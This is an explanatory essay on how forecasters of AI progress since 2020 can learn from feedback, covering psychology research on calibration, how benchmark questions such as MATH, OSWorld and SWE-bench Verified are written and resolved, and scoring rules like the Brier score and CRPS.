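# Rapid AI progress since 2020 as feedback for people who forecast AI

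## What it takes to learn from feedback on forecasts

AI forecasting means predicting, usually as a probability, what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do by some date or what effects they will have. Some forecasts are about next year's best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure AI systems. Others, called timelines, estimate when AI will match people at most or all kinds of work. Still others estimate the chance that AI will kill most of humanity or do comparable permanent damage. Since about 2020, AI has advanced fast enough that benchmark forecasts can often be checked within months, so forecasters can see how wrong they were and try again.

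Feedback sometimes makes people better forecasters. Psychologists have studied for decades when feedback improves judgment and when it doesn't. Most of their research is on subjects far from AI, but the results give a fair idea of what to look for.

### One trip round the loop

In an invented example, the best score on a mathematics benchmark in January is 35%, and a forecaster is asked whether any AI system will score above 60% by the end of December. She expects slow progress and answers 20%. In December the best score is 71%, so the question resolves "yes" under the rule that came with it (forecasters use "resolution" for both the settling of a question and its answer). A scoring formula combines her 20% with the "yes" and gives her a poor score, because she had put 80% on "no". She looks for her mistake, which may be that she overlooked a new training method or that she expects too little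 of AI on every benchmark. She revises her view and forecasts again the next January. A round is one such cycle, from forecast to visible error.

Forecasters can fail to get useful feedback for several reasons. If the question is vague, people argue about whether the event happened. If it concerns 2060, nobody can learn from the outcome for decades. Even a clear outcome teaches less than it seems to, since an event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and the forecaster in the example may have made no mistake. She needs a record of her answers to a series of questions to tell whether she was unlucky or tends to make the same error.

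### Who forecasts AI

Domain experts, here mostly AI researchers, forecast when someone surveys them. According to Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*, the researcher Katja Grace emailed leading AI scientists a long list of questions about future milestones in 2016, and 352 of them answered. She counted anyone who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two prestigious machine-learning conferences, as an expert. They knew the technology, but Alexander suggests that many of them might never have thought about the questions in those terms before the survey.

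Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers selected for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the work of psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, whose tournaments were mostly about world politics. Few superforecasters specialize in AI, and the reason to ask them about it is their record on other questions.

Anyone can register and forecast on open platforms, of which Metaculus is the best known. Most of its questions resolve within a month or a year, and the site then awards or deducts points based on how each person did against the others. It also combines everyone's forecasts into one published number, giving more weight to people who have been right before. Some Metaculus users are also superforecasters.

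### Regular environments and honest feedback

Whether any of these people can learn from results depends on their environment as well as their talent and effort. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, examines when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions.

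The first condition is a regular environment, meaning one with stable relationships between cues that someone could in principle identify and the events that follow. A burning building probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse, so a fire commander can learn them. There are probably no public signs of where a share price is heading, because traders would already have acted on them. An environment can be regular without being certain. In poker, for example, good play reliably improves the odds, even though any one hand can go wrong.

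The second condition is enough opportunity to learn those regularities, by which Kahneman and Klein mean prolonged practice with rapid and unequivocal feedback. Without feedback, a person can only guess, even in a regular environment. It is worse in one way to get plenty of feedback in an irregular environment, because some people will succeed by luck and mistake it for skill.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth made a related distinction between kind and wicked learning environments. As Learning Spy's *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015) summarises it, a kind environment provides accurate and reliable feedback, while in a wicked one the feedback is missing or biased. His example of someone in a kind environment is the meteorologist, who knows how weather systems develop and has a stream of current data. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* supports this example. It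 reports little or no overconfidence among US National Weather Service forecasters, expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, all of whom get regular feedback.

Kahneman and Klein illustrate a wicked environment with Hogarth's story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. He got fast, plentiful feedback, but every case made him more confident in a skill he didn't have.

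AI forecasters face a milder distortion because a question like "Will this happen by 2030?" can resolve "yes" any day before the deadline but "no" only at the deadline. Someone who reviews resolved questions in 2026 will therefore see too many cases of fast progress, unless they include only questions whose deadlines have passed.

Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, which they understand as recognising a familiar pattern. Fitting a line to past benchmark scores is more deliberate, but it still requires the future to resemble the past. Kahneman and Klein also warn that where regularities are weak, simple statistical rules tend to beat people, largely because the rules use weak cues consistently. That warning applies to deliberate forecasts too, so anyone who claims to have learned to forecast AI should have to beat a simple rule such as "the trend continues".

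### What feedback has taught people in experiments

Forecasters can get several kinds of feedback. Outcome feedback is just the result, such as learning that the team you gave a 70% chance of winning has lost. Performance feedback covers many of a person's judgments together. The most studied kind concerns calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the typical example of someone who learns that she is right only 65% of the time when she feels 80% confident, and concludes that she should say 65% when she has that feeling.

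The classic experiment is reported in *Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980). Trainees completed 11 sessions, each with 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions, and gave a probability for each answer. After every session, they received graphs and scores of their calibration and discussed them with an experimenter for five or ten minutes. They improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the subjects already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

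That speed is encouraging but also a reason for some doubt. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) took it as a sign that the trainees had learned to make simple adjustments to the size of the numbers they reported, rather than learning more about the questions. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also found that the gains carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others.

Adjusting one's numbers is useful, but a forecaster also needs discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that don't. A doctor who gives every unborn child a 50% chance of being a boy is almost perfectly calibrated but tells the parents nothing useful. Similarly, an AI forecaster could learn to add ten points to every benchmark forecast and still have no idea which benchmark's scores will jump next.

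Benson and Önkal (1992), in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, tested feedback on real forecasts instead of quiz questions. Subjects forecast 55 football games in each of four sessions and received different kinds of feedback before each of the last three. Outcome feedback had very little effect. Calibration feedback improved calibration in a single step between the second and third sessions. Neither calibration feedback nor feedback on discrimination improved discrimination, the ability to tell likely winners from likely losers.

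Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, gave some people feedback on their performance on art history questions and taught others about the subject. The performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not change discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. The people who learned about art discriminated better but became more overconfident. If AI forecasting works the same way, forecasters need to learn about AI as well as review their past scores.

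Not all the evidence is against outcome feedback. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, Onkal and Muradoglu (1995) had 68 business students forecast the weekly price changes of 34 stocks in Istanbul over four weeks. Even among students who saw only the prices, the calibration score, where lower is better, improved from 0.061 in the first week to 0.035 in the last. But an imaginary forecaster who gave every possible outcome the same probability every week would have improved by nearly as much, from 0.079 to 0.057, because the last week was easier. In the second week everyone had done very badly, including a rule that repeated the previous week's frequencies. On the overall accuracy score, where lower is also better, only the students with full performance feedback finished ahead of the imaginary forecaster, by 0.818 to 0.833. Without a baseline, nobody can tell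 whether a better score in a later round came from learning or from easier questions.

The largest test comes from the Good Judgment Project, the team led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, in which participants forecast 199 political and economic events. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive training or not. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look at how often similar events have happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

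Training in probability improved forecasts modestly, and the benefit lasted. Among people forecasting alone in the first year, the average score for forecasts made in a question's first week was 0.44 without the training and 0.40 with it. Zero is perfect on this scale, and answering 50% to every yes-or-no question earns 0.5. In the second year the scores were 0.46 and 0.42. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years of the project and reports a 6 to 11% benefit from training.

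Forecasters in every condition could see their own scores, so the experiment measured how much a lesson in reasoning helps people who already get feedback, not the effect of feedback itself. Chang and colleagues also found that people who practised more were more accurate, but participants chose how many questions to answer, and those who chose to answer more may differ from the rest in other ways.

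The project also produced the first superforecasters. After the first year, the researchers put the 60 best performers, about the top 2%, into five elite teams. Their results didn't slip back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the first year's had been luck. Their first-week score was 0.25, far ahead of every other group. Luck alone is a poor explanation for that lead, but because all 60 went into elite teams, the comparison can't separate their own skill from the benefit of good teammates. Kahneman and Klein had called long-range political forecasting a task at which people must fail, but some people can evidently do it over about three months.

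### Why AI forecasters had so little to learn from

Before 2020, the best-known questions about AI gave forecasters little feedback. The typical question was when machines would match human beings, and the typical answer was decades away. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median answer to one version was 2061. Alexander cites Platt's Law, the observation that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to land about 30 years ahead. A date that far away is close enough to interest an audience but usually too late for anyone to hold the forecaster to it.

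Grace did ask about nearer milestones, such as writing a high-school essay. But when Alexander graded the answers, he found it hard and subjective to say when AI had first achieved each one. When Grace repeated the survey in 2022, only 45 of the 740 respondents had taken part in the first, so most had no forecasts from that survey to learn from.

After 2020, questions about AI progress began to resolve quickly. ChatGPT met five of the 2022 survey's milestones about three months after the survey closed. Contest organisers started to ask for the best score on a named benchmark on a set date, one or a few years away, so that forecasters could compare their predictions with the actual score. In the feedback they provide, at least, such questions come close to Hogarth's kind environment. It is less clear whether benchmark progress is regular enough for the lessons of one year to hold in the next.

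There were also few AI questions at first. Alexander cites a check of Metaculus's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, of which 56 were about AI. By comparison, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees answered 200 questions before getting any feedback.

Skilled forecasters may not see where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein note that weather forecasters are better at predicting routine temperature and rain than hail. Kahneman worried most about professionals such as finance specialists and intelligence analysts, who gain confidence from ample feedback on short-term judgments and carry it over to long-term ones, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. Someone who has spent five years forecasting AI benchmark results and seeing the questions resolved, and who has a firm opinion about human extinction, could be in that position. An assessment of people who have forecast AI since 2020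 therefore needs to cover both whether they got better and whether they got better at judging the dangers of AI or only at predicting the next benchmark score.

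## How questions about AI progress are written and settled

A forecaster can mispredict a benchmark score without being wrong about AI. Sometimes the error comes from a change in the test, an unclear rule or the timing of an announcement. How often this happens depends on the people who write and settle the questions.

A survey of forecasts about AI in 2025 shows most of the choices that question writers face. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran it from November 2024 to January 2025 with researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It had 421 respondents. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) sets out the questions and their rules.

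### Writing the question

A question writer starts by choosing something to measure. "Will AI be good at using computers?" is too vague to settle, so AI Digest asked what the best score would be on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 everyday computer tasks such as updating a spreadsheet from pictures of receipts.

Without a benchmark, how a question is settled depends heavily on its wording. On Manifold, a site where people bet on questions, mostly with play money, one commenter on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* called the idea of an AI "getting gold" very ambiguous. An earlier challenge required developers to release their model before the contest, to prove that it hadn't seen the problems, but the Manifold question had no such requirement. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting surveys and tournaments, has tried asking people to predict how others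 will judge the outcome. Such answers are easy to misread, and the institute itself misreported the results of one of these questions and later revised its report.

The date a question asks about can greatly affect how accurate a forecast looks. In a contest that opened in August 2021, people predicted the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, as of 30 June 2022. Their combined forecast was 12.7%. On 30 June, Google published a model that scored 50.3%, up from a record of about 7%. Had Google waited one more day, the answer would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic instead of far too pessimistic. Asking about several dates helps, because a result that just misses one date counts towards the next. The contest also asked about June of 2023, 2024 and 2025.

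Companies also decide when to publish a score. One participant in two forecasting contests skipped a question about MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, because he had known GPT-4's result for months before its release.

Next, the writer says where the answer will come from. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) specified which leaderboard column would decide the question. The AI Digest survey relied more on a person's judgment. Lifland explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that he committed to staying anonymous on the leaderboard because he made the resolution decisions and chose the scoring method.

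Questions can be slow to settle even when the source is clear. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) closed to forecasts in June 2025 and was due to resolve two months later, but was still unresolved in mid-October. Of 111 questions that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy analysed, 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, and any record of accuracy leaves out the rest.

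### Which systems count

The hardest rules to write are those about which AI systems are allowed. AI Digest accepted any system that had no unfair advantage over the humans who took the same test and that cost no more than paying a person to do the work. On most of its benchmarks, this ruled out giving a system several attempts and automatically picking one that passed. For example, Binksmith and colleagues did not count the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems from real projects, because it was the best of five attempts.

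Although the figure of about 72% would not have counted as an answer, some forecasters extrapolated from it, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress and reviewed the survey's results.

A similar dispute arose over MATH. In August 2023, a paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. One reader saw nothing in the Metaculus question's text that excluded this result. Another replied that calculators had not been allowed since early 2022, but that restriction was in a comment under a different Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021). The restriction made sense because a system that can run programs can solve some contest problems by trying a thousand possible answers, which takes little mathematical skill. But a forecaster who had read only the question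 might reasonably have predicted what AI could do with ordinary tools, and would have drawn the wrong lesson from a result that excluded them.

Rules about training data can affect how a question is settled. The official MATH result for June 2023 was 69.6%. A variant of the same system scored about ten points higher but didn't count because its developers had trained it on data the rules excluded. The middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, so the official result fell just below that range, and the variant's score would have been at the top.

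Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had a more basic disagreement about FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred extremely difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI had reported a score of 32% for a model running inside OpenAI's own software. One trader said this was more than double Epoch AI's figure for the same model, and he considered it meaningless because other models hadn't had the same help. Another replied that people will use the model and software together. A question writer has to state whether the purpose is to compare models, which requires equal conditions, or to find out what AI can do, which requires letting developers try their best.

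The last choice is the form of the answer. A yes-or-no question about whether a score will pass 60% resolves the same way at 61% and 95%. Manifold's markets use brackets, which lose less information, but a new market had to replace its first one on FrontierMath after AI scores exceeded the planned range. AI Digest asked for a single best estimate and an optional range with an 80% chance of containing the result. That works well if people can make the range as wide as they like. The platform for the 2021 contest limited the width on some questions, which made some forecasters look more confident than they were.

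### Changes between the forecast and the answer

Some errors came from the information given to forecasters. AI Digest told respondents that the record on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%. Respondents who added a year's expected progress to 35% therefore started ten points too low.

Organisers also can't make anyone run the exact test a question specifies. AI Digest tied its Cybench question to the 40 original tasks in case the benchmark changed, but the winning score came from Anthropic, which had rebuilt only 39 of them. Another question named all seven tasks of RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, but Epoch AI reports that the final figure covered five.

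OSWorld changed much more. A notice on the *OSWorld* site announced a major upgrade on 28 July 2025, midway through the forecast year. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* gave the same data location as before, so the new tasks replaced the old ones. According to Epoch AI, the upgrade changed most of the instructions and grading functions, and the lab has since changed another 10% of the instructions.

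In the comments on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, a trader compared systems that had been tested on both the original and revised versions of the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% to about 36%, but an OpenAI agent fell from 36% to about 31%, so no simple adjustment could convert old scores into new ones. Lifland said at first that the question should be settled on the original version, and that he might have to estimate the score or void the question. In the end, scores on the revised version counted.

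Epoch AI first published a result of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so this doubled its error, from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The correction also moved the best AI system from below the human score of 72.4% to just above it, and would have changed the winning bracket on Manifold. A forecaster who read only the early version of the review would have thought her forecast was nearly right.

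LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming problems whose problem set changes by design. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a late 2025 survey that asked a panel to predict the best score on the test's hard section. Soon afterwards, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems for the third quarter of 2025. The institute notes that the question will resolve at 33% or more even if scores on later sets are lower. The best score across changing sets can therefore come from an easy set or from a better model. The sets are also small. A reader commented that 33% meant five problems out of 15, so each problem was worth nearly seven percentage points. The median expert's forecast for 2026 was 14%, or about two problems.

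A question can also become impossible to settle because the thing it asks about no longer exists. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates how dangerous its models' abilities are, from low to critical. AI Digest asked forecasters whether the rating for persuasion would reach "high" by the end of 2025, and the median answer was 40%. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, which voided the question, so forecasters got no feedback on their answers.

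The same revision changed how OpenAI tracked chemical and biological dangers. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the question about these dangers to resolve as ambiguous too, but it eventually resolved as "yes". When a question depends on a company's rating of itself, forecasters have to predict the company's decisions as well as its technology. Some respondents knew this and argued that OpenAI had reasons to report low risk.

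### Faulty tests

Even when it is clear which score to use, the score itself can be wrong, as OpenAI found when it examined SWE-bench Verified. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. OpenAI reported in February 2026 that 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests rejected working solutions that weren't written in one particular way. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad, for instance checking for features that the problem description didn't mention.

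That comes to about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. If none of them were solvable, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, and the result was 80.9%. The forecasters may have been too optimistic about AI, or they may have judged its abilities well but trusted the test too much.

Epoch AI had considered this explanation before the audit and doubted it. Other analyses suggested that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty, and in Epoch AI's own runs, 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But models may have solved some faulty problems from memory. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other fix. The audit doesn't show how much of the seven-point miss came from bad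 tests, but it makes the miss only weak evidence that forecasters should expect slower progress next time.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It then audited that benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company withdrew its endorsement. Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Broken tests lower scores and copying raises them, so a forecaster can't tell from a single percentage how much each affected it.

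### Saturated benchmarks and their replacements

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer show much improvement. Forecasting scores on it is then easy and uninformative. Barnett's question about MATH resolved at 94.8% in January 2025, with the community forecast at 95%. For a later date, the middle half of the Metaculus forecast ran from 94.7% to 98.8%. Someone who understood AI research could hardly forecast better than someone who had only noticed that scores can't exceed 100%. Faulty problems also matter more on a saturated benchmark, because they may be most of the problems that systems still get wrong.

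Benchmarks can stop being useful before forecasters have had much practice on them. The record on MATH rose from about 7% in August 2021 to 94.8% about three and a half years later. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and by February 2026 no longer considered it a suitable measure of leading models. Someone who forecast its score at the end of each year would have had only one useful round of practice.

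Tests without a percentage scale can also become too easy to measure further progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a system can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If one forecaster expects 24 hours by a certain date and another expects 40, those tasks can't show which forecast was closer. METR would need longer tasks, and people would then have to work out how the new results compare with the old ones.

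Replacing a benchmark whose scores are near the maximum makes room to measure further progress, but forecasters lose the score history they had learned from. *OSWorld2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor to OSWorld with much longer tasks. Epoch AI says that a skilled person needs about 1.6 hours for the median task, while the students who tested the original needed about two minutes. The new benchmark has one score for fully completed tasks and another that gives partial credit, so question writers have to specify which they mean. The best score on the original rose from 24.5% to 72.6% in about a year, but that doesn't show how fast scores on the new benchmark will change.

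Some lessons may carry over from one benchmark to another. In the AI Digest survey, several people argued that scores on any benchmark tend to rise quickly once they leave the bottom of the scale. But they can leave it suddenly. According to OpenAI's figures, the record on FrontierMath went from 2% to about 24% within two months of the benchmark's release, so a forecast made just before the jump was already out of date.

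Epoch AI has tried to create a longer-lasting measure, the Capabilities Index, by combining results from more than three dozen benchmarks. It presents the index as more stable than any one of them, and people can use it to forecast the same quantity year after year. But a point on the index has no obvious meaning in terms of tasks, so a forecaster who misses by five points still has to find out which abilities she misjudged.

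### Which questions get asked

People tend to write questions about measures that already exist and that they expect to change, because a benchmark that has seen no progress for years makes a dull contest. They also choose topics they think are important. According to Epoch AI, about half of the AI Digest survey concerned benchmarks related to AI research and development, because the survey was meant to track a worldview in which automating that research leads to a surge in AI's abilities.

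Sceptics object that the record of forecasting questions leaves out the fields where AI has disappointed. They point to the very optimistic claims about self-driving cars between 2017 and 2022, after which companies such as Cruise shut down. They also cite failed attempts by Tesla and several robotics firms to automate factory work. Fewer of those hopes became questions with deadlines and numerical answers. If more had, the record might contain many overly optimistic forecasts, and the impression that people expect too little of AI would be weaker.

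If question writers choose benchmarks where progress looks likely, that is a reason not to generalise from benchmarks to robots, but it doesn't explain the errors on the benchmarks themselves. Forecasters knew which test they were predicting and could see its past scores. If a writer chose Cybench because progress looked likely, forecasters could take that into account, yet their median was still 20 points too low. Choosing questions for their expected progress distorts the errors only if the writers know something that the forecasters don't. It is worse to choose questions in hindsight, from the benchmarks that became famous.

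Some outcomes also fell short of forecasts. The 2021 contest included a test of how well image-recognition systems withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, and they scored lower than forecasters expected. In the AI Digest survey, respondents greatly overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Much of the optimism about self-driving cars came from companies with a product to sell, so it is weak evidence of what careful forecasters would have predicted.

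The best response would be to ask more questions about fields where AI progress is slow. A trader in the Manifold dispute suggested counting the miles that cars drive without human help each year, or the total revenue from AI. Neither measure is capped at 100% or depends on good test problems. Questions about them still need careful rules. AI Digest asked about the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, leaving out Google and Microsoft because nobody could cleanly separate their AI income from the rest. Then xAI bought the social network X, and the organisers had to estimate how much of its revenue came from AI.

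## How forecasts are scored and rounds compared

A score is enough to rank forecasters who answered the same questions. To learn from her score, a forecaster also has to know whether she expected the wrong result, was too confident, or had bad luck.

### Scores for yes-or-no questions

The most common score for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave to "yes", and o is 1 if the answer was "yes" and 0 if it was "no". Lower scores are better. The forecaster in the opening example, who gave 20% to something that happened, scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it had not happened, she would have scored 0.04. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

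Some researchers add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles the score. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) uses this 0-to-2 scale, as the Good Judgment Project did. The first superforecasters scored 0.25 on it, which on the 0-to-1 scale is the score for answering 50% every time. Someone who is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on the 0-to-2 scale, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

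That person is perfectly calibrated and still scores well above zero. If the true chance of an event is p, the average score for a forecast of f, on the smaller scale, is:

Expected Brier score = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero if she states the true chance, p. The second term remains even for a perfect forecaster, and is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 90% chance. Nobody knows p for a single question, so nobody can split its score into error and luck.

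The formula also gives forecasters a reason to be honest, since any answer other than p makes the expected score worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if a forecaster can get her best expected score only by reporting what she believes. A rule can easily lose this property by accident. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed an index that uses the square root of the Brier score and said it was still strictly proper. A reader questioned this, pointing out that when there is only one question, the index depends only on the distance between forecast and outcome. Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim in March 2026. If the penalty is that distance, someone who believes the probability is 20% expects to lose 0.32 by reporting 20% but only 0.20 by reporting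 0%.

The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher is better, and the maximum is zero. Our forecaster's 20% scores −1.61. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, 0% on the correct answer scores minus infinity. The log and Brier scores differ most on near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event happens, the Brier score hardly distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1% (0.980 and 0.998), but the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences.

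### Scores for forecasts of a number

When a question asks for a number, a complete answer is a curve that is highest over the results the forecaster thinks most likely. The log score is the logarithm of the curve's height, or density, at the actual result. The score depends only on that point, so a forecaster gets no credit for putting most of her probability near the result.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give credit for being close:

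CRPS = ∫ (F(y) − 1{y ≥ x})² dy

F(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of y or less, x is the actual result, and 1{y ≥ x} equals 1 when y is at least x and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula takes the Brier score of the forecast that the result will be y or less, for every possible y, and adds up the scores. Lower is better. For a benchmark, the CRPS is in percentage points. If the forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the size of the miss, so the AI Digest survey's median forecast for OSWorld would score 12.6. The CRPS can therefore be used to compare people who gave one number with people who gave a whole curve.

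A third measure, the outcome percentile, is F(x), the share of the forecaster's probability that lay below the result. A percentile of 90 means she gave a 10% chance to anything higher. Unlike the Brier score, the log score and the CRPS, the percentile shows whether a forecast was too low or too high. It isn't itself a score, because 50 is no better than 60 on any one question.

### A worked example

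The following example is illustrative. It borrows two numbers from the 2021 contest, a forecast of 12.7% on MATH and a result of 50.3%, but the curves are invented. Suppose one forecaster uses a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean of 12.7 and a standard deviation of 8, which puts about two-thirds of the probability between 4.7 and 20.7. Another uses the same mean with a standard deviation of 20. For a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

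Log density = −ln σ − 0.92 − (x − μ)² / 2σ²

With σ = 8 and a result of 50.3, the log score is −2.08 − 0.92 − 11.05, or about −14.0. With σ = 20, it is about −5.7.

| | Standard deviation 8 | Standard deviation 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Log density if the result is 50.3 | −14.0 | −5.7 |
| Log density if the result is 12.7 | −3.0 | −3.9 |
| CRPS if the result is 50.3 | 33.1 | 26.8 |
| CRPS if the result is 12.7 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
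| Outcome percentile of 50.3 | 99.9999 | 97 |

The wider forecast's log score is about 0.9 worse if the centre is exactly right, and about 8.4 better if the result is 50.3. If these were the only two possible results, the wider forecast would have the better expected log score if the high one had at least a 10% chance. People who think jumps on benchmarks are fairly common can therefore expect a better score from wide intervals, even if they feel sure of the centre.

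Under the CRPS, the wider forecast would score better on average only if the high result had a chance of more than about 31%. Gneiting notes that the CRPS grows linearly with the size of a miss, while the log score's penalty for a normal curve grows with the square of the miss. One very large miss can therefore dominate an average log score. An analyst who uses both scores can see whether a conclusion depends on one or two questions.

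Intervals can also be too wide. In hindsight, the best standard deviation for this question was 37.6, the size of the miss, and it would have scored −5.0. Over a series of questions, the best single standard deviation is the root mean square of the misses, roughly their typical size, so a forecaster can use her own record to choose her next width. She should probably stretch the upper side more than the lower, because the curve with a standard deviation of 20 already puts 26% of its probability on outcomes below zero, which are impossible.

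Moving the centre would have improved the score more than any widening. A forecast centred on 40 with a standard deviation of 8 would have scored −3.8. But a forecaster can't tell from a single bad score whether to move the centre, widen the curve or do nothing. Even a faultless forecaster should see a result at the 97th percentile or higher about three times in a hundred. A result at the 99.9999th percentile is too unlikely to put down to luck, but the forecaster still has to decide whether the centre was wrong or the curve was too narrow.

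### Testing for bias over many questions

If a person's forecasts are well calibrated, about a tenth of outcomes should fall in each tenth of her percentile scale. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) explains how to interpret departures from this pattern. Outcomes that cluster at both ends suggest that her intervals are too narrow, while outcomes that cluster in the middle suggest that they are too wide. If the outcomes cluster toward one end, the forecasts are biased.

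The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks whether a departure is larger than chance would explain. At each percentile, the analyst compares the share of results that fell below it with the share that should have, then finds the largest gap. Suppose ten results fall at percentiles 22, 45, 55, 62, 68, 75, 82, 88, 93 and 98. Only one of the ten is below the 45th percentile, where 45% should be, so the largest gap is 35 points. With ten questions, the gap has to reach about 41 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, so luck could still explain these results, even though eight of the ten were above the forecaster's median.

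Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, used this test on Metaculus forecasts about AI. He first reversed the questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so that a high percentile always meant AI had moved faster than expected. He found no significant departure from uniformity across all the questions together. But forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and research papers, and these errors partly cancelled out. Analysts who suspect that errors differ by subject should test each subject separately, even though each test will have fewer questions.

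Prieto also noticed that when forecasts were too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the forecasts were well calibrated, the second range should hold four times as many results as the first. This suggests that the forecasters were overconfident on those questions as well as too optimistic.

Uniform percentiles are necessary for good forecasts but don't guarantee them. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 forecasts by several imaginary forecasters, including an ideal one who used all the available information and one who gave the same broad historical distribution every time. Both had nearly uniform percentiles, but the ideal forecaster had narrower 90% intervals (3.29 units wide against 4.65) and therefore a better average CRPS (0.56 against 0.78). Checking for uniform percentiles also becomes unreliable when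 results depend on one another, as when one new model settles several questions.

### What a baseline adds

To measure how far a forecaster beats a baseline, meaning a simple rule applied to the same questions, meteorologists use a skill score:

Skill = (forecaster's score − baseline's score) / (perfect score − baseline's score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, the baseline gets 0, and anyone worse than the baseline gets a negative score. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger report in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 on a set of general questions. Against a baseline that always forecasts 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25, their skill score is 0.68. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, meaning that forecasters can sometimes expect a better score by misreporting their beliefs,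 but for the Brier version this gain becomes negligible with many independent forecasts.

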